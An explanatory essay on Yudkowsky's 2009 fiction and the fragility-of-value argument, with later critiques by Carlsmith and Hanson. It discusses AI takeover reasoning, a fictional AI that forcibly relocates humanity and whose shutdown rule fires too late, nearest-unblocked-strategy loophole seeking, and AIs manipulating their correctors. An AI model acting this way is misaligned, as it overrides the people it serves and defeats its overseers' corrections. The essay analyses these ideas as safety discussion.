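# Two 2009 stories about fragile human values: "Failed Utopia #4-2" and "Three Worlds Collide"

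## Where the two stories came from

The American AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky published two works of science fiction, the short story *Failed Utopia #4-2* and the novella *Three Worlds Collide*, on the blog Overcoming Bias in January and February 2009. In *Failed Utopia #4-2*, an AI told to make people happy builds a paradise that almost everyone rejects on arrival. In *Three Worlds Collide*, a human starship meets two alien species, one that regards eating its own young as the heart of morality and one that wants to rid every other species of pain. Readers often take both as illustrations of the fragility of value, the claim that a future shaped by nearly all of human values could be worth almost nothing if certain single parts were missing.

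### Yudkowsky and Overcoming Bias

Yudkowsky was 29 when the stories appeared, going by the birth date (11 September 1979) in the EA Forum's *Eliezer Yudkowsky*. He had co-founded a small research charity, the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. There he worked on what he called Friendly AI, an artificial mind whose design makes it benevolent towards people. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, an early report for the institute, he had already separated the question of whether anyone can build a mind equal or superior to a human one from the question of whether the world would be better off for it. He also discussed how the psychology of such a mind would probably differ from ours.

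Overcoming Bias was a blog about errors in human reasoning and how to reduce them. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, ran it, and Yudkowsky posted there almost every day. By early 2009 he had written several hundred posts on probability, evolution, the meaning of moral words and the future of AI, and he expected his readers to have read them.

In the last months of 2008 the two men argued on the blog about how fast an AI could improve itself. Yudkowsky thought that a single AI good enough at AI research to redesign itself might quickly pull far ahead of everyone else. Hanson expected progress to come from many competing projects that learned from one another, with no sudden leap by any of them. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the exchange as a book.

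Yudkowsky's scenario ends with a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human at nearly every task. A cheap chess program already beats every living grandmaster at chess, and a superintelligence would have a similar advantage in areas such as engineering, planning and persuasion.

How such a machine would use its abilities depends on what it values, and Yudkowsky relied on the philosophical distinction between terminal and instrumental values. An agent values something terminally if it wants it for its own sake, and instrumentally if it wants it as a means to something else. A woman who takes a bus across town to see an old friend values the friend's company terminally and the bus ride instrumentally, so she would give up the bus without regret if the friend moved in next door. On Yudkowsky's view, greater intelligence makes an agent better at achieving its terminal values but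 does not determine what those values are. A superintelligence with a badly chosen terminal value would have no reason to exchange it for a human one, and would pursue it too skillfully for anyone to stop it.

### Fun Theory and the turn to fiction

If someone is going to choose the goals of such a machine, it matters what a good future contains. Yudkowsky took up that question in Fun Theory, a series of posts from December 2008 to January 2009 on what would make a very good future worth living in. GreaterWrong, which mirrors the archive where the posts now sit, dates *Prolegomena to a Theory of Fun* to 17 December 2008, and *High Challenge* and *Complex Novelty* to within the next three days. *Singularity Fun Theory* (Yudkowsky, 2002), which predates the blog, had already listed questions such as whether eternal life would be boring, and whether "blissing out" one's pleasure centre is the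 highest form of existence.

In *Fun Theory*, Yudkowsky presents the series as part of the complexity of value thesis, which holds that humans value many things that do not reduce to one simple principle. GreaterWrong's wiki entry *Fun theory* includes pleasure, aesthetic stimulation, love, social interaction, learning and challenge among these values. A future that maximised only pleasure would miss most of them.

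Yudkowsky's *Serious Stories* (8 January 2009) opens with the claim that every Utopia ever constructed, in philosophy, fiction or religion, is a place where you would not want to live. George Orwell had made much the same complaint in an essay on why socialists do not believe in fun. He argued that people can imagine happiness only by contrast, which is why Dickens can make a poor family look happy over a roast goose, while the inhabitants of perfect worlds have no gaiety.

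Yudkowsky started from the craft of fiction. Writers learn from manuals that stories need conflict or, as blunter authors put it, pain. When he was younger, he imagined a successful AI as a safe genie that granted wishes, and he concluded that nobody could set a story in such a world because a wish would solve any problem. He thought this was a problem for novelists. Later he came to suspect that it was a warning about the world itself, and he set out the argument in three steps: a world in which nothing ever goes wrong contains no stories worth reading; you would not want to live in a world you would not want to read about; so a good life needs some pain.

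Yudkowsky did not fully trust this argument, and its weak step is the middle one. People can admire a tragedy without wanting to be in it. He granted that the criteria for the best story differ from those for the best life, and he looked for other explanations of why happy stories are less compelling. Perhaps a story needs striving, and the pain is incidental. Or perhaps happiness cannot "shout loud enough" to a human reader because our brains make intense pain much easier to produce than intense pleasure, a flaw in the brain that might be repaired. A commenter suggested that readers value painful stories because they can bear the pain in them.

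Yudkowsky ends the post undecided between two futures. One is that of David Pearce, a philosopher who wants to use technology to abolish suffering in all sentient life. Yudkowsky wrote that Pearce was "very probably right" that this is feasible. He called the other future the path of courage. It would remove the kind of pain that grinds down and destroys a mind, and make people stronger, but leave pains such as broken legs and broken hearts. He leaned towards courage, but allowed that he might only be afraid of a world so different from his own, and closed with "I don't know." Just over three weeks later, in *Three Worlds Collide*, he gave an alien species a programme close to Pearce's and made the question he had left open the crisis of the plot.

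*Eutopia is Scary* followed four days after that essay, on 12 January. "Eutopia" is Yudkowsky's word for a future that really is good, as opposed to the tidy Utopias of literature. He imagines Benjamin Franklin arriving in the early twenty-first century. Franklin would probably agree that life had improved, but he would also be amazed, disgusted and frightened. By the same reasoning, a future much better than the present should shock us because it is better. Yudkowsky cautioned that shock is no evidence that an idea is right, since most possible changes are for the worse.

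The post also describes an experiment in fiction. Yudkowsky had tried to invent a better world in which he would be out of place, by adding every arguably good idea that offended him. For example, people there consider it rude to discuss science in public, just as it is rude to tell a filmgoer how the film ends, and there are no textbooks. To his surprise, the result attracted him more than any of his sober proposals, so much that he hesitated to publish it and had revealed only glimpses of the setting. He was therefore already using fiction to find out what he thought of possible futures before he wrote the 2009 stories. He defended the practice in *(Moral) Truth in Fiction?* (9 February), arguing that fiction communicates experience while nonfiction communicates knowledge, but he warned that readers may treat an invented event as something they had actually seen happen.

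Machines that look after people against their will were already familiar in science fiction. In Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (1947), robots directed to serve people and guard them from harm take over nearly every activity, because someone might get hurt doing it. They stop people from driving and using tools, and eventually from being unhappy, by operating on the brains of those who object. In Roger Williams's novel *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect*, which he put online in 2002, a computer follows a version of Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to harm a human or let one come to harm. The computer gains control over matter itself and applies the rules without limit, so nobody can die, and some people fill their time with elaborate simulated deaths. In both stories, a powerful machine follows a kind-sounding instruction literally. *Failed Utopia #4-2* belongs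 to the same tradition, whether or not Yudkowsky had either story in mind.

### The order of publication

The two stories came out within three weeks of each other. Between them, the Fun Theory sequence ended and the essay *Value is Fragile* was published. GreaterWrong lists all the dates in Universal Time.

| Date (2009) | Post | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| 8 January | *Serious Stories* | essay |
| 12 January | *Eutopia is Scary* | essay |
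| 20 January | *Interpersonal Entanglement* | essay |
| 21 January | *Failed Utopia #4-2* | short story |
| 26 January | *31 Laws of Fun* | summary of Fun Theory |
| 29 January | *Value is Fragile* | essay |
| 30 January | *The Baby-Eating Aliens* | novella, part 1 |
| 31 January | *War and/or Peace* | part 2 |
| 1 February | *The Super Happy People* | part 3 |
| 2 February | *Interlude with the Confessor* | part 4 |
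| 3 February | *Three Worlds Decide* | part 5 |
| 4 February | *Normal Ending: Last Tears* | part 6 |
| 5 February | *True Ending: Sacrificial Fire* | part 7 |
| 6 February | *Epilogue: Atonement* | part 8 |

The short story takes about nine minutes to read by the site's estimate, and the eight-part novella about eighty. Yudkowsky released the novella a part a day, so its first readers argued over each part before they had seen the next. Some doubted that it belonged on a blog about human bias, and one asked whether it might better suit the sister site, Less Wrong, a community blog that Yudkowsky was then preparing. His introductory post there is dated 23 February on GreaterWrong, after both stories were complete. His old posts were moved to Less Wrong, so readers today usually find both stories there.

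### What the stories were for

*Interpersonal Entanglement*, posted the day before *Failed Utopia #4-2*, is about love and companionship in a very good future. In it, Yudkowsky objected that giving everyone a made-to-measure artificial partner would cut people off from one another, because he thought the trouble real people take to suit each other is part of what gives their lives depth. The Less Wrong wiki describes the story in one line as illustrating some of the essay's ideas. This summary fits the plot and the date, but a wiki editor wrote it later. Yudkowsky said in the comments that he had written the story in one night, which is a reason not to read too much into its smaller details.

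In the preface to the novella *Three Worlds Collide*, Yudkowsky says he wrote it "to illustrate some points on naturalistic metaethics and diverse other issues of rational conduct". Metaethics is the study of what moral words mean and what, if anything, makes moral claims true. A naturalistic account explains this in terms of the ordinary physical world, and Yudkowsky based his on the values that evolution happened to build into human brains. Aliens are a convenient test of such an account because evolution would have given them different values. "Rational conduct" covers how the crew reason and make decisions under pressure. Yudkowsky gave a more casual reason to the reader who wanted the story moved elsewhere, saying that Less Wrong was not ready yet and that people were asking him then what sort of values aliens might have.

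Neither the wiki summary nor the preface mentions fragile value, so reading the stories as tests of that claim relies on the posts around them. Those posts support the reading well for the novella, but less well for "Failed Utopia #4-2". Yudkowsky published *Value is Fragile* the day before part one of the novella, and began it with an imagined opponent who is content to leave the galaxy to beings nothing like us. Two days after the essay, his readers were reading about humans negotiating with such beings. He later wrote in *(Moral) Truth in Fiction?* that he had been careful to argue his case openly before he risked publishing the novella. But he did not list the arguments, and he had been posting on metaethics since the previous year, so he may have meant those posts as much as the essay on fragility.

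The short story came eight days before that essay, so it cannot have been written to illustrate the essay. It followed *In Praise of Boredom* (18 January) and *Sympathetic Minds* (19 January), which discuss two human traits that Yudkowsky thought indispensable and did not expect an arbitrary AI to share. He was evidently thinking about single missing values that week, but he did not state the general claim in the form readers now attach to the story until the essay of 29 January. That essay takes about six minutes to read and, by his own account, rested on three quarters of everything he had posted to the blog.

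## What it means to call human values fragile

Yudkowsky argues in *Value is Fragile* that any future will contain "almost nothing of worth" unless it is shaped by a goal system with "detailed reliable inheritance from human morals and metamorals". A goal system is whatever determines which outcomes an agent, human or artificial, works towards. Metamorals are the standards by which people revise their morals, as when someone gives up a prejudice because it conflicts with her principle of fairness. "Detailed" means that a rough resemblance to human goals is not enough, and "reliable" means that the inheritance cannot depend on luck.

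The thesis allows for a future that does not look human. Yudkowsky told his imagined opponent that he would welcome a galaxy of strange beings whose pleasures he could not understand and who traded goods he could not imagine. But he thought such a galaxy would exist only if someone who wanted variety worked to bring it about, and the wish for variety is itself a human value. He expected that without such an agent in charge, the universe would be "tiled with paperclips". The phrase comes from a standard thought experiment about an AI whose only terminal value is the number of paperclips in existence.

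Later in the essay, Yudkowsky uses "fragile" for a narrower claim, that some dimensions of human value, more than one but not all, are such that losing any one of them would leave the future worthless. A dimension is one thing people care about that could be missing while the rest stay in place. If he is right, a goal that matches human values in all but one or a few respects can be as bad as a goal with nothing human in it.

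### Two neighbouring claims

Fragility is a different claim from the complexity of value, the thesis from Fun Theory that human values do not reduce to one principle, though readers often confuse the two. A vegetable soup with twenty ingredients is still good without the celery, so something complex can be robust. Simple things can also be fragile, such as a bicycle lock that stays shut when only three of its four digits are right. Complexity does not imply fragility, but it makes fragility more worrying, because the more parts human values have, the more chances there are to leave one out when describing them to a machine.

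The other related idea is Yudkowsky's view that intelligence does not determine an agent's goals, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom later named the orthogonality thesis. Someone could accept this and still be optimistic about AI. In *Value fragility and AI takeover* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith compares AI to a gun, which can shoot at many targets, and asks whether it follows that nobody can aim it. If a rough aim at human welfare were good enough, orthogonality would be a minor worry. Fragility makes it a serious one because it implies that the acceptable targets are a tiny part of the range, so a rough aim will probably miss them.

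### Three minds with one value missing

Yudkowsky supports the claim with three imagined minds. The first has every human value except boredom, by which he means the desire not to do the same thing over and over. It works out the single best experience and replays it until the end of time, everywhere it can ever reach. The experience may be as good as any that a human has had, so anyone who finds this future dismal must be objecting to the repetition.

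The second mind knows which feelings humans most enjoy, but not that those feelings are supposed to be about something. It feels as if it has made an important discovery, found the perfect lover and helped a friend, but it has done none of these things. Yudkowsky says it has become its own experience machine, a term from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who asked in 1974 whether people would plug themselves into a device that gave them any experiences they liked while their bodies floated in a tank. Yudkowsky adds that the mind falsely feels it is meeting constant novelty. A designer who remembered boredom, but described it to the machine as a need to *feel* novelty, could therefore end up with the same repetitive future as one who forgot it.

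In the third case, an optimiser, a system that steers the world towards whatever its goal specifies, has every human value except the value of subjective experience. It makes genuine discoveries, but it is not conscious, so nobody is there to enjoy them. Yudkowsky said he did not know whether this was possible, because consciousness still confused him. The case cannot arise if a mind must be conscious to pursue all the other human values.

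People agree more about some of these examples than others. In *An even deeper atheism*, Carlsmith reports that several of his friends see nothing wrong with repeating the best experience forever, or with living in an experience machine. He knows a few people who care less than Yudkowsky about consciousness, but he calls theirs a fringe view. The verdict most people would share is therefore the one on the unconscious universe, which Yudkowsky doubted was possible.

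All three cases also involve leaving a value out. Carlsmith credits the AI researcher Katja Grace with observing that these are quite specific ways of being slightly different from human values. Elsewhere Yudkowsky made a broader claim. He imagined an exact, thousand-byte specification of worthwhile happiness and said that the value an AI created would fall off rapidly as someone altered the bytes. The three cases are evidence only about leaving a value out, not about getting its content slightly wrong.

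### The premises, and whether value has many parts

Yudkowsky did not write out the full defence, which he thought would take more than a day even to summarise. A reconstruction takes four premises:

1. Human value has several dimensions.
2. Some of them are such that losing one ruins the whole.
3. Other minds will not acquire these dimensions by default.
4. A powerful optimiser pushes the world to the extreme of whatever it does value.

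If engineers build a superintelligence without matching its goals to human values in detail, those goals will probably leave out at least one crucial dimension of human value. The superintelligence will rearrange the world to suit the goals it has, and the resulting world will contain none of what was left out and be worth almost nothing.

Hedonists, who hold that pleasure is the only thing good in itself, reject the premise that value has several dimensions. They think friendship, knowledge and novelty matter only because they are pleasant. Yudkowsky replies that natural selection favoured ancestors who made friends and found things out because those habits helped them have surviving children, yet people want friends for their own sake. In his account, selection turned the subgoals of reproduction into unconditional emotions, which left us with many terminal values rather than one.

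This explains why humans have many desires, but it does not settle the old dispute over hedonism. A hedonist can accept the whole history and still say that the desire for pleasure is the only one that survives careful reflection. The usual reply is that most people would refuse the experience machine, but she can answer that they are merely attached to the lives they already have.

Human values may be fragile even if only pleasure matters, because it can still be easy to get wrong exactly which pleasure is best. Carlsmith asks what would stop hedonists from splitting into camps with slightly different conceptions of the best pleasure. Each camp would want to fill the universe with its own kind and might regard the others' as nearly worthless.

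### How the parts combine

The premise that some losses ruin a whole future faces a simple objection. If the value of a future is the sum of the values of its parts, losing one part removes only that part's share. A future without novelty would then be worse, but still mostly good.

For example, suppose an optimiser must split someone's thirty units of resources among three goods, and the value of the result is the product of the three amounts. The best split gives each good ten units, for a value of 10 × 10 × 10 = 1000. An optimiser that ignores the third good will maximise the product of the other two by giving them fifteen units each, so the true value of its choice is 15 × 15 × 0 = 0. By its own measure, this split scores 15 × 15 = 225, compared with 100 for the even split.

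Now suppose that value is the sum of the square roots of the three amounts. The square root means that each extra unit of a good adds less than the one before, but no good depends on the others. The even split is again the best, and is worth 3 × √10, or about 9.49. The optimiser that ignores the third good again chooses fifteen, fifteen and zero, which is worth 2 × √15, or about 7.75, 82% of the maximum. The optimiser makes the same error and the same choice as before, so the difference between a total loss and a modest one comes entirely from how the goods combine.

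The example can also show the difference between leaving a value out and caring about it too little. If the optimiser counts the third good but gives it a reduced weight, that weight is the exponent on the third amount in the product, and it multiplies the square root of the third amount in the sum.

| Weight on the third good | Split if value is a product | Value kept | Split if value is a sum of roots | Value kept |
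|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 10, 10, 10 | 100% | 10, 10, 10 | 100% |
| One half | 12, 12, 6 | 86% | 13.3, 13.3, 3.3 | 96% |
| One tenth | 14.3, 14.3, 1.4 | 29% | 14.9, 14.9, 0.1 | 86% |
| None | 15, 15, 0 | 0% | 15, 15, 0 | 82% |

Even when value is a product of several goods, an optimiser that cares half as much as it should about one of them keeps most of the value. The loss is catastrophic only when the optimiser ignores a good or nearly ignores it. With ten goods instead of three, ignoring one still destroys everything if value is a product, but loses only about 5% of the value if value is a sum of square roots, so in the second case more complexity makes value less fragile.

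Yudkowsky's caveat that some single losses are survivable implies that human value is partly a sum and partly a product. A future without music would be poorer but still worth having, so music behaves like a term in a sum. Consciousness is the best candidate for a factor in a product, because no number of discoveries seems to make up for the absence of anyone conscious to make them. Novelty is harder to place. In a future that repeats one experience, the first run still has whatever worth it has, so that future is nearly worthless only in comparison with what the same resources could have produced. Nobody has derived a formula for how these values combine. In 2024 Carlsmith asked for a more rigorous account of when fragility holds. He suspected that people's picture of it came from examples like Yudkowsky's and from very abstract arguments, and that neither was enough.

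### Boredom and exploration

The most specific dispute was over the premise that other minds will not acquire the crucial values by default, and it was about boredom. The objection is that every capable mind will have something like boredom because boredom is useful, and that minds without it will lose out in competition and disappear. An animal that never tried a new feeding ground would starve when the old one failed, and a mind of roughly human power that keeps doing the same thing is probably stuck with a second-rate solution. Any agent that has to learn about its world must explore it.

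Yudkowsky answered with a standard problem from AI research, the trade-off between exploration and exploitation. In one version, a gambler has a thousand tokens and ten slot machines that pay out at different, unknown rates. Trying a new machine early gives the gambler information that can improve later choices, but by the last token there are no later choices to improve. A sensible gambler therefore tries each machine often enough to form a good estimate of its rate, then puts nearly all the remaining tokens into the best one. Yudkowsky argued that the vast majority of possible expected utility maximisers, agents that choose whichever action does best on average by their own measure, would likewise explore efficiently for a while and then repeat the best option they had found.

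Human boredom is different, because people go on wanting new music and new conversations even when what they gain later will never make up for the effort. Yudkowsky describes this as a demand for "a steady trickle of novelty for its own sake", and regards it as one particular algorithm that happened to evolve. Any learning agent will value exploration instrumentally, but humans also value it terminally, and the difference shows only when exploration no longer serves other goals.

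A defender of the objection can point out that this moment may be very far off. The real world has far more than ten options, and it changes. Even a paperclip maximiser would have to master nuclear fusion, space travel and the dismantling of planets, and its history might be interesting. The interesting period could indeed be long, but Yudkowsky's distinction still holds. The machine does research in order to make paperclips, so it will stop when further research would yield fewer paperclips than spending the same resources on production. Competition does not change this, because it rewards agents that explore efficiently, whether or not they enjoy it.

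Yudkowsky did not think that boredom was unique to humans. He rated the chance of sharing the human kind of boredom as medium for an evolved alien species and low for a paperclip maximiser. He rated the chance of having counterparts of pleasure and pain as high for the aliens and medium for the maximiser, reasoning that natural selection could easily find learning from reward. He rated a sense of humour as low for both. These rough guesses make the premise a matter of degree, more plausible for an artificial mind than for an evolved one, and more plausible for some values than for others.

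Another objection is that a superintelligence would notice that its goal was worthless and rewrite it. Yudkowsky answers that calling a goal worthless requires a standard, and the only standard the machine applies is the goal it already has. A paperclip maximiser that considers whether to start caring about friendship will predict that this would lead to fewer paperclips, and decline. Carlsmith quotes a later version of the argument. When an agent has a false belief, its predictions fail and reality "hits back", but nothing in the world corrects an agent for having an unusual goal. Someone who believes that moral facts bind all minds will not accept this argument, unless she thinks a mind could know those facts and not care.

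The way engineers now build AI systems weakens the premise. In 2009 Yudkowsky was reasoning about a mind whose goals somebody would have to write down, but today's systems begin by learning from an enormous amount of human writing. Carlsmith (2025), in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, observes that they therefore pick up concepts such as honesty and harmlessness early, before anyone has shaped their motives. Having these concepts makes a system more likely to end up with goals based on them. Natural selection, by contrast, could not have given early humans the goal of spreading their genes, because they had no concept of a gene. Carlsmith grants that a system can understand honesty perfectly and be indifferent to it, so the premise could still be true.

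### Optimisation at the extremes

The last premise is about what happens when a very capable agent pursues a goal close to ours. The nearest thing to a formal argument that Carlsmith could find comes from work on Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one when people aim at it. The relevant variant is extremal Goodhart, in which a measure tracks the real goal over an ordinary range but not at the extremes. For example, sweetness was a fair sign of nourishment for our ancestors, who chose among fruits and roots. But a chemist who searches all possible substances for sweetness will find sucralose, which has almost no food value.

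Carlsmith's version compares a true utility function, which scores every possible world by its actual worth, with a slightly wrong one. The two scores are correlated among familiar worlds, but a powerful optimiser searches a much larger space of possible worlds, where the correlation breaks down. Knowing that a world scores highest on the wrong function then gives no information about its true score, so the best guess is that it is worth what a random arrangement of matter is worth on average, which to most people is almost nothing.

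The argument for fragility depends on the correlation breaking down completely, and Carlsmith says its defenders need to explain much better when and why that happens. It never happens in the invented example with square roots, where the optimiser that ignores the third good goes as far as it can towards its own goal and still produces a world with 82% of the true value.

Another objection is that a capable agent need not push anything to the extreme. Carlsmith's counterexample is an agent that wants at least one paperclip to exist, which would be content with the universe of an agent that wants as many as possible. More realistically, an AI might get 99% of what it wants from a small amount of resources, or might have principles about how to act as well as goals about how the world should end up. The standard reply is that if any part of its goals can always use more resources, that part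 will determine what happens to most of the galaxies. This leaves open whether an AI will have such a part.

How hard an AI optimises matters most when its goals are nearly right. Even mild optimisation for paperclips produces very little that humans want, because paperclips are nothing like human values. As an example of nearly right goals, Carlsmith imagines an AI that tries to be helpful, harmless and honest but has slightly wrong concepts of all three. In ordinary circumstances it might behave almost the same as an AI with the right concepts, and it is unclear how hard it would have to optimise before the two behaved very differently.

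### Fragility between humans

Carlsmith noticed that the argument from extremal Goodhart applies to any two agents whose values differ slightly, including two humans, and not just to humans and machines. On Yudkowsky's account, Carlsmith's friends who accept experience machines would destroy all value if their ethics shaped the future. If they would still hold these views after careful reflection, they are in effect paperclip maximisers relative to Carlsmith. Classical utilitarians want the greatest surplus of happiness over suffering, while negative utilitarians want only the least suffering. The two groups agree about most practical questions, but with unlimited power, classical utilitarians would aim for a universe full of bliss and negative utilitarians might settle for an empty one. Egoists differ even more, because each wants good things for a different person.

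Carlsmith follows the reasoning to an absurd conclusion, which he neither believes nor attributes to Yudkowsky. If small differences in values are fatal, you cannot trust anyone else with the future, or even yourself next year, because a book or a love affair may change your values a little. He thinks a great many humans, given power over the future, would do far better than filling it with paperclips. But someone who accepts fragility has to explain why it does not lead to the absurd conclusion.

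One answer is that humans would converge on similar values after enough reflection. In the first essay, Carlsmith treats this as a convenient empirical hypothesis that nobody has properly defended. He is more hopeful in *Value fragility and AI takeover*, where he asks whether slightly different people would reach slightly different values after reflection, and whether a future optimised for one set of reflective values would be poor by the standards of a slightly different set. Ordinary human differences become disastrous only if both answers are yes. His best guess is that slightly different versions of one person would often end up with the same values. When he tries to picture other people's ideal futures, he would not be surprised if they seemed very good to him.

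He also notes that fragility depends on who is judging. According to the argument, you will value another agent's ideal world about as much as a random one. But someone who cares only about preventing suffering would find a random universe of rocks or paperclips acceptable, so the fragility claim fails for that person. It also fails for agents that give some weight to how things go by other agents' standards. A powerful agent with a little of this niceness could satisfy other people's values along with its own, unless theirs require a large share of the universe.

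Carlsmith points out that people have never had identical values, and that they live together under laws and rival powers that mostly keep any of them from gaining absolute power. So the danger described as fragility may come as much from the concentration of power in one agent as from flaws in that agent's values. He does not think a balance of power is enough, since a universe divided among makers of paperclips, staples and thumb-tacks is hardly better than one full of paperclips. A commenter on the essay argued that if the arrival of powerful beings with different values were bad for us in itself, population growth would be too. He doubted that anyone would be better off on an Earth of 800 million people than on one of 8 billion, even with a larger share of the power.

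If values are fragile, an AI with nearly human values might also find the future humans would choose as worthless as we would find the one it would choose. Carlsmith argues that this matters when taking control would be difficult and risky for the AI, because an AI that expects a tolerable life under human government has less reason to try. When taking control would be easy, fragility hardly matters to the decision, since an AI that expected to get 99% of what it wanted from a world run by humans might still take over for the last 1%.

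### The argument since 2025

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book arguing that a superintelligence built with current methods would kill everyone. The book revived Yudkowsky's old disagreement with Robin Hanson. In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, Hanson (2025) takes the book to argue that training reveals little about what a mind will want later, and that joyful or valuable minds are rare among possible minds. He objects that this "proves too much", because human descendants will also change through culture and selection, and the same reasoning would imply that their lives are worthless. He considers two reasons AI might be different, that it will change faster and that human desires are less pliable. He finds neither convincing, because human culture changes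 quickly and makes people very pliable. He also expects joy and happiness to be common among minds.

One reply under Hanson's post compares minds to engines. Most ways of banging iron together do not make a working engine, but skilled engineers can still change an engine's design and keep it running. Only random changes are almost sure to ruin it. The analogy answers the objection that if values are fragile, any change to them must be bad. The disagreement is then about who directs the change and how well they understand it. Hanson had asked why this should look worse for AI than for culture, which nobody directs.

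Carlsmith's 2025 essay, which he wrote shortly before joining the AI company Anthropic, disagrees with the book. For the sake of argument, he accepts fragility for agents that aim at long-term outcomes and optimise for them extremely hard, but he denies that anyone needs to build such an agent. His alternative is an AI that follows instructions and refuses to seize power, even if it would be bad at designing a universe.

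Carlsmith thinks this second aim tolerates more error. A program that sorts photographs can have a slightly odd concept of a cat and still sort nearly all of them correctly. If the same program is asked for the most cat-like image possible, it may produce something bizarre, because the search favors images that its concept gets wrong. Refusing to do forbidden things resembles the sorting task. Carlsmith imagines an AI that cares about "schmonesty", a concept that agrees with honesty throughout the AI's training but differs from it in some unusual cases. Such an AI might never meet a case where the difference was dangerous. People's concepts of honesty also differ in odd cases, and they still trust one another. Carlsmith considers the arguments he has seen for the fragility of value underdeveloped, and he has seen no comparable argument that the disposition to follow instructions safely is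 fragile. He still calls it extremely dangerous to rely on powerful machines whose motives nobody understands.

Yudkowsky, too, has moved the emphasis away from near misses. In a comment that Carlsmith quotes, he says the book "does not go very hard on the old Fragility of Value thesis" because current technology is too crude to come that close. He expects an AI whose goals look roughly right during training but whose favourite world turns out to be nothing like what its makers hoped for, rather than one that cares about love, fun, consciousness and novelty but has no place for music or freedom. By that standard, the engineers who built the AI in "Failed Utopia #4-2" were unusually successful, since it gets a good deal of human happiness right.

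## How the AI in "Failed Utopia #4-2" goes wrong

A single programmer, who never appears, built the AI in "Failed Utopia #4-2". The AI tells his history as a fairy tale to a man named Stephen Grass. In the tale, a fool who is almost wise finds a lamp that holds an infant genie, still too weak to grant much. He keeps it secret for years, teaches it, and prepares a wish. The wish is only for people to be happy, because he thinks that contains every other wish.

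The programmer was careful. He taught the genie old lessons about happiness, such as that hard work improves people, unearned wealth ruins them, and love lasts longer than the pleasure of owning things. When the young genie asked about other methods, like drugs, pleasant lies and lives arranged from outside, he gave it no desire to lie, to arrange lives or, above all, to tamper with anyone's mind or personality. His list eventually reached 107 precautions. Then, sooner than he expected, the AI made itself vastly more intelligent over about three hours.

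Stephen wakes in a stone cell, in a younger body. The fingertip he once lost to a knife is back, but his wedding ring is gone. A weeping woman, more beautiful than anyone he has ever met, is with him. The AI appears as a withered old figure and explains what it has done. Stephen will no longer age, guards in the air will prevent lethal violence, and his body will repair any smaller injury. He can live on cake, and his body is capable of more pleasure than before, but his mind is unchanged. Food is easy to gather, but there is no industry or fast transport, so he and his neighbours will have to rebuild science and technology.

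The AI then tells him something it expects to make him unhappy for a while. Men and women, it says, can make each other somewhat happy but not most happy, because each sex is too different from what the other wants. It could fix this only by altering their minds, which it will not do. So it has sent all the men to one place and all the women to another, and has created new partners for both. The men's partners are the verthandi, named after one of the Norns, the fates of Norse mythology. The woman in the cell is a verthandi and is five minutes old.

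According to the AI, the divided species will be considerably happier after about a week. Stephen's wife, Helen, and their daughter, Lisa, are alive and well, but he will not see them for decades, and the AI predicts that Helen will not stay faithful for that long. Stephen asks it to die. It answers that about 89.8% of humanity has now asked the same, and that one of the precautions will take effect at 90%. Then it vanishes, leaving its changes in place. Stephen walks out into the night, sees the Earth as a blue spark in the sky, and realises that he is on Mars.

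### One goal and a list of prohibitions

The AI chooses the possible world with the most happiness among those its 107 precautions don't rule out. Adding a precaution removes options but doesn't change how the AI ranks the rest, because it ranks them only by happiness.

Suppose, with invented scores, that drugging everyone yields 100 units of happiness, rewriting people's minds yields 90, separating the sexes yields 80, and curing disease while leaving families alone yields 60. A programmer forbids the first two, hoping the AI will choose the last. The AI instead separates the sexes, because that is the highest-scoring option still allowed. If the programmer had forbidden that too, the AI would have looked for another option scoring just under 80.

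Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article on a reference site about AI safety, gives a longer example. Engineers give an AI the goal of human happiness, and at first it tells jokes and helps landladies take out the garbage. As it grows more capable, it plans to give people heroin. The engineers add a penalty for that, so it turns to cocaine. They penalise a whole list of drugs, and it starts to research one that is not on the list. After further penalties, it considers building a separate machine to administer the heroin, then paying humans to do it, then running an advertising campaign. Finally it goes back to helping with the garbage and appears safe. Once it is too capable for anyone to edit, it notices that it could alter human brains to produce extreme quantities of their own opiates.

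In Yudkowsky's story the programmer has no such series of warnings. He writes his list for a young AI and apparently draws part of it from the AI's own questions. Those questions cover only methods that a weak mind could think of, so separate planets are unlikely to have come up.

The pattern does not appear in every domain. In noughts and crosses, an engineer who forbids the centre square can check that none of the other eight is equivalent to it. Chess has far too many positions for such a check, but its rules define winning exactly, so nobody needs to patch the goal. Human happiness has neither safeguard, because there are an enormous number of ways to produce it and nobody has an exact definition of the kind worth having.

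An exchange in the cell shows how narrowly the AI's precautions apply. One forbids the AI to lead people to think they understand artificial intelligence when they do not, so it avoids the term. When the verthandi uses the term in front of Stephen, the AI shrugs, because it did not choose her words. Similarly, the rule against arranging people's lives evidently did not cover moving more than three billion men to Mars.

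The shutdown rule takes effect too late because it counts requests, which people can make only after they know what has happened. One commenter asked why the threshold was not 70% or 50%, but a lower one would have helped little here, since the AI moved everyone before anyone could object.

Another commenter found the rule puzzling, because an AI that can predict all of Stephen's arguments should also have predicted its own shutdown. Someone replied that the rule might simply order the AI to stop when the condition is met, without making the AI want to avoid that condition. This doesn't fully resolve the puzzle, since an AI that wants people to be happy could do more for them if it kept running. The same reply suggested that the programmer might instead have foolishly attached enormous value to the shutdown itself, which would resolve the puzzle because the AI would then have tried to be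 hated as quickly as possible.

Arbital suggests confining an AI to kinds of action that people have approved, instead of letting it do anything not yet forbidden. *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* considers giving the AI many examples of corrections so that it can infer very different ones, such as a ban on imprisoning small children. One risk is that the AI learns to manipulate the people who correct it. A comment there describes an early real case of the problem, in which Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko devised strategies for a naval wargame. Changes to the rules acted as patches, and several times the program found a similar strategy that the new rules allowed.

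A commenter on the Arbital article, addressed as Paul in the reply, doubted that anyone would build a system to maximise one thing and add penalties for the bad ways of getting it, because the approach "looks totally doomed". He agreed with the reasoning but took it as an argument against building AIs with explicit goals at all. The reply suggested that even his preferred kind of system would probably end up searching a very large space for the best option, and so would run into the same difficulty. "Failed Utopia #4-2" does not help settle that dispute, because its AI has the design that Paul rejects.

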